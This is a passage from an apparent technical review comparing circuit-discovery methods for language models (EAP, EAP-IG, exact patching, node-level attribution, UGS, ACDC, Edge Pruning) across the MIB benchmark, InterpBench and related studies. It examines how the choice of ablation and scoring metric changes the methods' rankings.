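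At the node level, adding integrated gradients usually helps. NAP-IG beats NAP in ten of eleven settings and loses by 0.01 in the other, MCQA in Llama-3.1. The benefit is less consistent at the edge level, where plain EAP already scores close to zero in several settings.

Both node-level methods beat random selection in every setting, though by only 0.05 to 0.07 on the two ARC tasks in Llama-3.1. NAP-IG beats IFR in every setting except ARC Easy in Llama-3.1.

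A researcher can rely on MIB to choose between edge attribution and the weaker methods, whatever the task. MIB is less reliable for choosing among EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations, because results on one model or task are a poor guide to results on another.

### Two methods whose rank swings widely

Exact edge patching (EActP) has the best score in the table on IOI in GPT-2, 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, it scores 0.49 on IOI and 0.36 on MCQA. These scores are worse than those of both node-level methods and far worse than those of plain EAP (0.15 and 0.07), which was designed to estimate exact patching with less compute. Three results from two models are enough to show that exact patching is unreliable, but too few to show how often it fails.

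IFR's scores range from 0.22 on arithmetic to 0.83 on IOI, both in Llama-3.1. In that model, it beats NAP on arithmetic but does worse than random on IOI. It also does worse than random on IOI in Gemma-2 and on ARC Challenge. Mueller and colleagues describe IFR as significantly better than random in most cases, which fits the arithmetic and MCQA results better than the ARC results, where IFR beats random by at most 0.10.

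A circuit can do worse than one that recovers nothing only if it has negative faithfulness or overshoots the full model by a wide margin. IFR's CPR on IOI in Llama-3.1 is 0.09, which suggests negative faithfulness, meaning that keeping the edges IFR selected moved the model further from the right answer than ablating everything did. This can happen because IFR measures how much a component contributes to the next one's input, whether or not that contribution helps with the task.

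One of these two published numbers is probably wrong. IFR's scores are never negative, so ranking them by signed or absolute value gives the same circuits, and CPR and CMD should add up to at least 0.999. They do in the other ten settings, within rounding, but here they add up to 0.92. If CMD is wrong, its correct value is at least about 0.90. If CPR is wrong, its correct value is still well below the 0.25 of a random ranking. Either way, IFR does worse than random on this task.

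### Did exact patching simply see too few examples?

Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have performed worse because its long running time forced them to use fewer examples. They did not rerun it with more examples, so this explanation is untested in MIB. It also does not easily explain the GPT-2 results, where exact patching came first despite using fewer examples than the other methods.

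Arora and colleagues provide an indirect test. They patched whole attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time on all the benchmark's tasks and models, and compared the results with integrated gradients on the same components. Their scores are CPRs on the validation set, where higher is better:

| IOI, whole components | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
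| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.59 | 1.52 |

Exact patching again matches the gradient method on GPT-2 but does worse on the other models. On the remaining eight combinations of task and model, counting addition and subtraction separately, each method does better on four. Exact patching's weakness is therefore not limited to Mueller and colleagues' runs, and it seems to be worst on IOI.

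The experiment doesn't rule out a shortage of examples, though. Arora and colleagues report at most 144,000 forward passes per task. Llama-3.1 has 1,057 components, counting the input, so even the largest budget allows only about 136 prompts per component. A direct test would be to run exact patching on Qwen-2.5 with increasing numbers of prompts and check whether its CMD approaches EAP's.

### Does it matter that methods score edges independently?

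The second explanation is that effects estimated one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. But Mueller and colleagues themselves point out that UGS evaluates many edges together and still does not come first.

Scoring attention heads independently can rank the wrong ones highest, even when it measures each effect exactly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in GPT-2's IOI circuit. Patching gave the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, although the intact model relies on the name movers. When the researchers held components downstream of the patched heads at their clean values, so that those components could not compensate, the order reversed, with effects of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

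They also built JuntaLearner, which learns a ranking by patching sets of heads together, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. A statistical model fitted to their training runs predicts that, in all three language models they tested, this schedule gives better faithfulness than patching single heads throughout.

JuntaLearner's benefit over exact patching was small, however. Averaged over fifteen combinations of task and model, JuntaLearner with one configuration per model had a faithfulness score of 0.59 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. Exact patching of single heads, ranked by signed effect, also scored 0.59. With the same kind of ranking, EAP scored 0.53 and EAP-IG 0.48. In that comparison, measuring each head's effect accurately mattered more than considering heads together.

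It is hard to blame exact patching's poor results on Qwen-2.5 only on scoring edges independently, because EAP, a cruder version of the same score, also treats edges independently and did much better on that model. An approximation can have an advantage by accident, as EAP-IG-inputs does on an OR gate, but plain EAP has no such advantage on that gate.

More accurate independent scores can also help. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to nonlinearities in the network downstream of the patched component. A gradient assumes that the output changes in a straight line, so they add a second-order term for the curvature:

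effect ≈ g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient of the metric and H its matrix of second derivatives. The method never computes H in full, only its product with δ, which takes one more backward pass. It still scores each component separately, yet it improved the recovery of known heads on IOI and greater-than. Some of EAP's errors are thus errors of estimation, which a joint search is not needed to fix.

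Still, a joint search can improve on independent scores when it starts from them. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) started edge pruning, which adjusts all edges together, from EAP-IG scores and got better results than EAP-IG-inputs across MIB's tasks. This supports the view that scoring edges independently is one source of error among several, but it doesn't show that independent scoring caused the particular failures in the table.

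### Are node circuits just too expensive?

Third, Mueller and colleagues argue that NAP and NAP-IG probably score poorly because node-level circuits can't be as sparse as edge circuits under MIB's size rule.

The size rule surely lowers the scores of node-level methods, but Arora and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't the only cause. They scored whole heads and MLP blocks and measured circuit size as a share of the components, so outgoing edges no longer counted toward it. With five interpolation steps, NAP-IG still had an average CPR of only 0.82 on the validation set, compared with 1.56 for the edge-level EAP-IG-inputs. With ten steps, NAP-IG rose to 1.30, while EAP-IG-inputs barely changed, from 1.56 to 1.61.

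On IOI in Qwen-2.5, the extra steps raised NAP-IG's score from 0.25, the same as a random ranking, to 1.37. Both runs used the same size rule, so the original failure came from bad attribution scores. Five steps were evidently too few for the node-level method, though they were enough for edges.

This test differs from MIB's in that it uses CPR and its nodes are whole components, whereas Mueller and colleagues ran NAP on single neurons. Nobody has yet rerun the neuron-level baselines with more steps and scored them by CMD, so NAP-IG's 0.320 average is better evidence against five-step NAP-IG under MIB's size rule than against node-level circuits in general.

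### The ablation used to find the circuit

All the attribution scores so far come from counterfactual ablation. Mueller and colleagues also ran EAP with two other replacement values, the mean activation and a learned constant, but still tested the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation during discovery | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Mean of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
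| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.075 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.191 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – |

Counterfactual ablation beats mean ablation in all eleven settings, by margins ranging from 0.02 on ARC Challenge to 0.26 on IOI in GPT-2. The averages in the last column were again calculated for this report. They differ by about 0.12, which is over four times the gap between the best and worst averages among the three counterfactual methods in the first table.

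The choice of ablation can cancel the advantage of edge-level methods over node-level ones. With mean ablation, the edge-level method EAP performs worse than the node-level method NAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 and on MCQA in Qwen-2.5.

Mueller and colleagues say that mean and optimal ablation score similarly. This is true on IOI but less true on MCQA, where optimal ablation is 0.10 better. They also simplified optimal ablation. Li and Janson train the replacement values together with the mask, so that the values suit the circuit. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues first learned a constant for each component, starting from its mean and training for at most 1,000 steps, and then ran EAP with these constants.

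Counterfactual ablation leads partly because of how EAP scores edges. EAP multiplies a gradient by the difference between the clean activation and its replacement. Suppose an edge carries only the information that the sentence mentions Mary and John. The counterfactual prompt mentions them too, so the difference is zero and so is the edge's score. Mean ablation replaces the activation with an average over many prompts with other names, which is different, so the same edge can score high and enter the circuit. Including it doesn't improve the circuit's MIB score, because the counterfactual run would have supplied the same value anyway.

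The main objection to the comparison is that circuits found with counterfactual ablation have an advantage because the test uses the same ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected the result for that reason. They add that counterfactual pairs isolate the intended distinction more precisely, but scores from a counterfactual test don't distinguish between these two explanations.

Their fifth model offers some independent evidence because its correct edges are known and its score doesn't involve ablation. The order reverses on this model, with an AUROC of 0.78 for mean ablation, 0.77 for optimal ablation and 0.73 for counterfactual ablation. The differences are small and come from one model trained on one task, but they don't suggest that counterfactual ablation finds the true edges more reliably.

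*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives a different reason to use mean ablation. In its early experiments, activation patching made it much easier to get good scores, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying. Mean ablation gave much more complete circuits. This fits the example of the edge that carries both names, since a complete account of the behaviour would probably include that edge.

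Changing the ablation in the test can also change the scores. Miller and colleagues retested the hand-found IOI circuit and got lower faithfulness when they replaced activations with values from other individual prompts than when they used means. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated nodes, but not when they ablated edges, which is what MIB ablates. When they used means, faithfulness also rose as they averaged over more prompts.

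A fair comparison would require finding circuits with each kind of ablation and testing every circuit with all of them. If counterfactual discovery still performed best under a mean-ablation test, the objection would fail. MIB's baseline table has only the counterfactual test, so it supports the narrower advice to find a circuit with the same ablation that will be used to judge it.

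## Does the order hold when the scoring rule changes?

EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on both of MIB's scores, CMD and CPR. Much of the order below it differs between the two, and different methods come first on other kinds of score.

### CPR against CMD

The table gives Mueller and colleagues' CPR scores on the public test set. Higher scores are better, even when a circuit outperforms the full model, although outperforming it counts as an error under CMD. "EAP, mean" is EAP with mean ablation during discovery, and a dash means the method needed too much time or memory.

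| Setting | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | EAP | EAP, mean | EActP | UGS | NAP-IG | NAP | IFR | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 1.29 | 0.68 | – | – | 1.52 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
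| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | – | – | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.35 | – | – | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.33 | – | – | 1.71 | 1.47 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.13 | – | – | 1.87 | 1.69 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
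| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.08 | 0.26 | – | – | 1.53 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.34 | – | – | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.80 | – | – | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 1.56 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.47 | – | – | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

EAP-IG-inputs outperforms plain EAP much more consistently on CPR than on CMD. It scores better in all eleven settings on CPR, but on CMD it scores better in four, worse in three and the same in four. The extra compute for integrated gradients is therefore reliably worthwhile when the goal is to find the components that help with a task, and much less reliably so when the goal is to copy the model.

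Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It equals

1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) ),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The value is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Eight entries have scores in every setting, if random selection counts as one. On MCQA in Llama-3.1, they rank as follows:

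| Method | CPR rank | CMD rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| NAP | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| EAP | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| IFR | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Random | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| EAP, mean | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The squared rank differences add up to 70, so the rank correlation is 1 − 420/504, or 0.17. On IOI in GPT-2 it is 0.90. Random selection raises both correlations because it ranks last or nearly last whichever score is used. Without it, they are −0.11 and 0.85.

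The rankings by CPR and CMD correlate at about 0.83 or higher in six of the eleven settings. The other five are MCQA in all three models (0.78 in Qwen-2.5, 0.64 in Gemma-2 and 0.17 in Llama-3.1), ARC Easy in Gemma-2 (0.63) and IOI in Qwen-2.5 (0.54). The rankings by mean CPR and mean CMD across the settings correlate at 0.90, so the averages hide most of this disagreement.

Node-level methods account for much of the difference between the CPR and CMD rankings on MCQA. NAP-IG has the best CPR of any baseline on MCQA in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and it leads on the private test set too. It also ties for second place on ARC Easy in Gemma-2, but in Llama-3.1 its CPR on both ARC tasks is 0.26, no better than random. Mueller and colleagues write that node circuits do poorly on both metrics. This fits the CMD results, where NAP-IG's average is about four times as high as plain EAP's (lower is better),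 but on CPR the two averages are almost the same (0.89 and 0.93).

A CPR of 1.87 means that faithfulness averaged about 1.87 over the whole range of circuit sizes, so the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than Llama-3.1 does. This may be because NAP-IG picks single neurons, so it can keep the helpful part of a component's output and drop the part that works against the answer, whereas an edge method has to take the whole vector.

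### Methods that change places

On IOI in Qwen-2.5, exact patching scores much worse than EAP on CMD (0.49 against 0.15) but much better on CPR (1.21 against 0.26). MIB ranks edges by absolute score for CMD, which may partly explain the reversal, since this can penalise a method for correctly identifying strong negative edges.

EAP's CPR of 0.26 is slightly below random, even though the same edge scores produce a respectable CMD. This would happen if EAP gave an essential edge a large score with the wrong sign. The edge would then rank near the top by absolute score but near the bottom by signed score.

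UGS ranks lower on CPR because its scores are probabilities, which are never negative. Both rankings therefore give the same circuits, and MIB cannot use a negative score to leave out edges that lower the right answer's logit. Circuits that matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 0.999. UGS gets 0.97 and 0.98 on IOI, but still trails methods whose circuits overshoot the model. Mueller and colleagues find its lower CPR unsurprising, since UGS trains its mask to preserve the model's behaviour.

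CPR is also less stable than CMD between the two test sets, at least on ARC Challenge. EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 0.98 on the public questions and 0.31 on the private ones, where IFR leads with 0.47. The CMD of EAP-IG-inputs is 0.22 on both sets. Each set has 586 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop in CPR, and one of the published columns may contain an error.

Besides a plain average, the public leaderboard shows an average of the scores after applying a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. A CPR of 3.20 becomes 0.96 and one of 0.98 becomes 0.73, so a single very high score counts for less. The top four methods in the table above keep their order under this rule.

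### Finding a circuit that researchers trained into a model

MIB's fifth model has six layers of four heads each and was trained to contain a simplified IOI circuit. On this model, the benchmark scores methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a true edge above a false one.

| Method | AUROC | Mean CMD on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.095 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.191 |
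| EAP, optimal | 0.77 | – |
| UGS | 0.74 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.075 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.068 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.606 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.320 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.724 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.394 |
| EActP | 0.28 | – |

EAP-IG-inputs ranks first overall on CMD and CPR but ties for sixth on AUROC with IFR, which often does no better than random on the other models. Across the eight methods with full coverage, the ranking by AUROC correlates at 0.60 with the ranking by mean CMD and at 0.41 with the ranking by mean CPR.

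Exact patching does worst, with a score of 0.28. A method that knew nothing would score about 0.5, so exact patching does separate true edges from false ones, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, about level with EAP. NAP's scores also run in the wrong direction. A sign problem is one possible cause, though nobody has shown it. Random selection scored 0.44 rather than 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little on one small model.

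The training procedure comes from Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Each model starts from a short program, whose variables the researchers assign to particular heads and MLP blocks. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Swap one program variable for its value on another input, make the matching swap in the transformer, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
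2. Swap the output of a component that has no assigned variable, and penalise any change in the transformer's answer.
3. Run the transformer normally and penalise wrong answers.

The second step is new. Without it, unassigned components could still contribute to the model's output, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did. Training continued until the model passed every test of the first two kinds on validation data.

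Which components belong to the correct circuit still depends on the ablation. Training penalises an unassigned component only if swapping in its value from another input changes the output, so the component may write a constant that later components rely on. In one of the models, zeroing an unassigned component changed the output on every input.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of these models, giving each method one edge-level AUROC per model. ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Subnetwork Probing with a mask on edges came close behind. ACDC beat the original node-level Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004) with an effect size of 0.74, meaning that a randomly chosen ACDC score exceeds a randomly chosen node-level score about 74% of the time.

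This is clearer than the 2023 comparison on hand-found circuits, where ACDC and Subnetwork Probing each came first in some cases, but it does not give a full ranking. ACDC differed significantly from edge-level Subnetwork Probing, while EAP with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from either. Gupta and colleagues conclude from this that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC, but with only 16 models, the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. One model was also an exception to the order, with every method but plain EAP beating ACDC.

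Plain EAP did poorly, probably because of the flat gradients that integrated gradients were meant to fix. The gradients in these models were very small, which Gupta and colleagues suspect comes from training the models to perfection. They ran EAP on classification tasks with cross-entropy, a loss that barely changes near its minimum. MIB uses the logit difference, which has no such minimum, and this may be why plain EAP scores a decent 0.73 there. So a method's rank on known circuits depends on how the circuits got into the model and on the metric used in the search.

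### When the circuit with the better score behaves worse

A faithfulness score can also rank two circuits in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this happens when both circuits have the same number of components. They used four tasks whose circuits had been found by hand (IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym completion) and ten InterpBench models. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (an edge-level form of Subnetwork Probing) with 30 random seeds on each, which produced 1,680 circuits, all cut to the size of the known circuit.

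Each circuit then got two scores. The first was its KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts. The second, behaviour, was how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, even when that answer was wrong. (On greater-than, any later year counted as correct.) Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better KL score has the worse behaviour score. The table shows average behaviour scores, in per cent, on the four language-model tasks, followed by the percentage of misranked pairs for three ablations in the KL test.

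| Source of circuit | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring | Acronym | Misranked, values from other prompts | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.0 | 99.7 | 34.0 | 87.7 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 90.5 | 95.8 | 27.9 | 84.3 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 98.1 | 99.7 | 34.5 | 83.0 | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 94.7 | 98.7 | 36.0 | 85.5 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
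| Edge-SP | 85.6 | 99.8 | 37.2 | 33.1 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

With circuit size held equal, the four language-model tasks have three different winners: EAP-IG on IOI, Edge-SP on greater-than and docstring, and ACDC on acronyms. EAP-IG wins on all ten InterpBench models, with at least 99.7% agreement. Plain EAP's agreement varies most on these models, from 25.8% on one to 99.7% on another. Edge-SP got at most 300 training updates per run, so its 33.1% on acronyms may be due more to that limit than to learned masks themselves.

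The misranking rates are based on pairs of circuits from the same method, so they don't measure how often KL divergence would put two methods in the wrong order. EAP-IG's rate of 24.4% also doesn't mean it is a worse method than Edge-SP. When a method's circuits all perform almost equally well, as EAP-IG's do on IOI, small differences decide their order, so it reverses easily.

Most of the reversals are small. When the KL test used values from other prompts, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was 0.67 percentage points on the language-model tasks. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is two answers out of 300, because each prompt ran with three different sets of replacement values. Only 36 of these 959 reversals led to a loss of five points or more, compared with 506 of 2,192 with zero ablation.

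Changing the ablation mattered more than changing the metric. On the language-model tasks, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. Ablating with zeros instead of values from other prompts raised the rate for KL to 41.2%. The metrics differed more on InterpBench, where logit difference misranked 21.7% of pairs and KL 8.7%.

Geng and colleagues blame the replacement values, which give the circuit's own components inputs they would not normally receive. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the excluded connections to their normal values in both. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the order on both the validation prompts and new prompts. The search tried up to 50 sets per pair, which made success easier, but for 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the groups of connections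 was enough.

The measure of good behaviour has the same weakness, since it also runs the circuit with values from other prompts. The experiment therefore shows that two ablation-based scores disagree, and it relies on an assumption about which is right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could give the same answers as the model without using the same mechanism.

### Changing the ablation in the test

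Miller and colleagues are usually cited for the claim that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation. Their main experiments retest individual circuits that people found by hand, and the scores change a great deal. The IOI circuit's score rises well above 100% when they ablate edges instead of nodes, then falls when they ablate every token position instead of the specified ones.

Even the order of averaging and dividing can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, for an average of 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of increase on the real IOI circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per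 cent.

The third language circuit is for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating the entire model with mean activations leaves about 33% of answers correct, the same as guessing. Ablating it with activations from another athlete's prompt leaves 0% correct, because that athlete always plays a different sport. The choice of ablation therefore changes the bottom of the scale as well as the circuits' scores.

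Each of these tests involves one circuit, so none shows two discovery methods changing places. Only an experiment on the two compiled Tracr models compares methods. In 2023, ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP all did poorly on these models when run with counterfactual values but scored against an answer key suited to zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a key that matched the type of ablation used in the search, all three methods tied by recovering both circuits perfectly. They also changed Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score edges instead of nodes, so the new key may not fully explain the improvement.

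The order does reverse in newer data. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small with three ablations. The last three columns show how many of the model's wrong answers the circuit reproduces.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean | Faithfulness, counterfactual | Faithfulness, optimal | Errors, mean | Errors, counterfactual | Errors, optimal |
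|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 | 15.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

With mean ablation, EAP-IG scores closest to 1 and Edge Pruning furthest from it, but with counterfactual ablation Edge Pruning scores closest. Circuit size can't explain the change, because both tests use the same circuits. The selection rule may have contributed. For EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, Zhang and colleagues picked the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 on validation prompts with counterfactual ablation, so Edge Pruning's circuits had already passed a similar test.

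On the docstring task, a different circuit ranks first under each type of ablation. A 52-edge ACDC circuit scores closest to 1 under mean ablation, a 129-edge ACDC circuit does under counterfactual ablation, and the hand-found circuit does under optimal ablation.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains what a model does should also reproduce the model's wrong answers. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on only 884 of the 100,000 IOI prompts, so average faithfulness barely reflects how well a circuit reproduces those errors. Zhang and colleagues scored agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

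With mean ablation, the ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits agreed with GPT-2 on 97.3%, 99.1% and 98.3% of its correct answers, but on only 11.8%, 41.7% and 11.4% of its errors. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half the errors. All three circuits reproduced fewer than that, and ACDC and Edge Pruning far fewer, because they usually gave the right name where GPT-2 gave the wrong one.

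Overshoot is part of the reason. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.486 favours the right name more than the model does on average, so it can answer correctly where the model is narrowly wrong. This overshoot would raise its CPR score. But an average faithfulness close to 1 doesn't ensure that a circuit reproduces the model's errors, since the hand-found circuit averages 0.956 and reproduces only 15.2% of them.

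On IOI, EAP-IG reproduces the most errors under all three ablations, but its circuit has 20% of the model's edges, compared with about 1% for the other two methods. Larger circuits do seem to reproduce more errors. On the docstring task with mean ablation, ACDC's 52-edge circuit reproduces 37.2% of them and its 129-edge circuit 53.3%. Testing whether EAP-IG is better at capturing errors would therefore require circuits of equal size, which the IOI comparison lacks.

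Some of the gap between correct answers and errors arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change the model's choice. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were just as nearly tied. In Llama-3.1 on ARC Challenge, the gap disappeared for EAP-IG circuits with 2% of the edges, as agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. On IOI with mean ablation, gaps of 40 to 82 points remained for all four circuits.

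A circuit can fail to reproduce a model's errors because it leaves out relevant heads. GPT-2 wrongly completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The hand-found circuit omits heads that read the object word, and these affect which name the later heads copy. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to restore at particular token positions and made 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

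Giving errors more weight during the search was less successful. When errors made up half of ACDC's training loss, the share reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Matching the score to the purpose

CPR is useful for finding components that push a model towards the right answer, for example to strengthen them. EAP-IG-inputs is the baseline to start with, although NAP-IG is worth trying on multiple-choice tasks. A high CPR value is not evidence that the circuit explains the model, because of overshoot.

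CMD is the better score for explaining how a model normally behaves. It measures average behaviour, so it needs a second measure alongside it: agreement on the model's errors, compared across circuits of equal size. Error agreement matters more for diagnosing a particular failure, because a circuit that answers correctly where the model fails is missing the cause of the failure.

AUROC on a trained-in circuit is the most direct test of whether a method finds the right edges. It is useful for developing new methods, preferably across many models, as in InterpBench. It is less useful for choosing a method to run on a large language model, since IFR scores highly on MIB's small model but badly elsewhere.

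## Where do ACDC and learned masks rank when they are included?

MIB's baseline table has no row for ACDC or Edge Pruning, and UGS has scores in only three of the eleven settings. Other comparisons include these methods, but their results conflict. In one 2026 comparison, ACDC's circuits keep most of a model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size keep very little. In another from the same year, ACDC ranks last of six methods, far behind EAP and EAP-IG.

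### UGS in three settings, ACDC in none

UGS has an average CMD of 0.09 across its three settings. This is close to plain EAP's 0.08 but worse than EAP-IG-inputs (0.04) and EAP-IG-activations (0.03). On IOI alone, UGS averages 0.03 and EAP averages 0.09.

UGS's rank therefore depends on MCQA, which has only 110 training prompts, compared with 10,000 for IOI. UGS has to learn a probability for each edge, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B has roughly 180,000 edges if they are counted as in GPT-2. UGS may have had too little data on MCQA, but nobody has tested that.

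ACDC would be hard to run on most of the benchmark. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, a single ACDC run on a model with one billion parameters and about 10,000 edges took up to 3.5 hours on an A100 GPU. Llama-3.1 8B has about 54 times as many edges, counted the same way, and each forward pass takes about eight times as much compute. At that rate, a run at one threshold would take about two months, and MIB requires circuits of nine sizes.

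### Edge Pruning against ACDC and EAP

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods in GPT-2 Small, using counterfactual ablation for everything outside the circuit. Unlike earlier comparisons, theirs scored the circuits on prompts that were not used in the search. The tasks were IOI with one sentence template, IOI with 30 templates, greater-than, and gendered pronouns (completing "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he").

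On single-template IOI and the pronoun task, Edge Pruning's larger circuits were about as faithful as those of the best alternative, and its small ones were slightly more faithful. It was clearly ahead on the other two tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that a single template or a choice between "he" and "she" is simple enough for ACDC's local search and EAP's gradients to work well.

The next table shows each circuit's KL divergence from the full model on 30-template IOI, where lower is better. Each circuit omits 96.6% of the edges and keeps about 1,100.

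| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

If the full model were certain of its answer, a circuit with a divergence of 0.25 would give that answer a probability of 78%. The probability would be 40% at a divergence of 0.92 and 3% at 3.47. At this size, ACDC does worse than a circuit that splits its probability evenly between the two names, which would score 0.69. More data helped Edge Pruning and ACDC a little but did not help EAP.

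Edge Pruning's run time rose only from 46 minutes on 200 examples to 51 minutes on 100,000, where it was faster than EAP. Bhaskar and colleagues did not run ACDC on the largest set because it was already too slow on 400 examples.

On IOI with 30 templates, an Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the edges (about 390) was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2% (about 1,040).

Edge Pruning trains directly on KL divergence, the score in the table. ACDC also uses KL divergence, so the comparison between those two is fair in this respect, but EAP cannot use it. This doesn't fully explain the gap between EAP and Edge Pruning, because Edge Pruning's circuits also performed best on all four tasks when scored by logit or probability difference.

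The absence of EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time, is a more serious gap. Bhaskar and colleagues also left out the older mask methods, saying that ACDC had done much better in 2023. That overstates ACDC's lead over Subnetwork Probing, which was only 0.90 to 0.86 even in the settings that suited ACDC best.

Edge Pruning also ran on a much larger model than any in MIB. In CodeLlama-13B, it found a circuit for evaluating Boolean expressions that had 1,041 of the model's 3.88 million edges and an accuracy of 79.25%, against 82% for the full model. A second circuit, for prompts that included worked examples, had 1,464 edges and reached 87.25%, against the full model's 89.25%. There are no results from a competing method to rank these against, but they show that learned masks can handle large models given enough hardware.

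### UGS against ACDC and EAP

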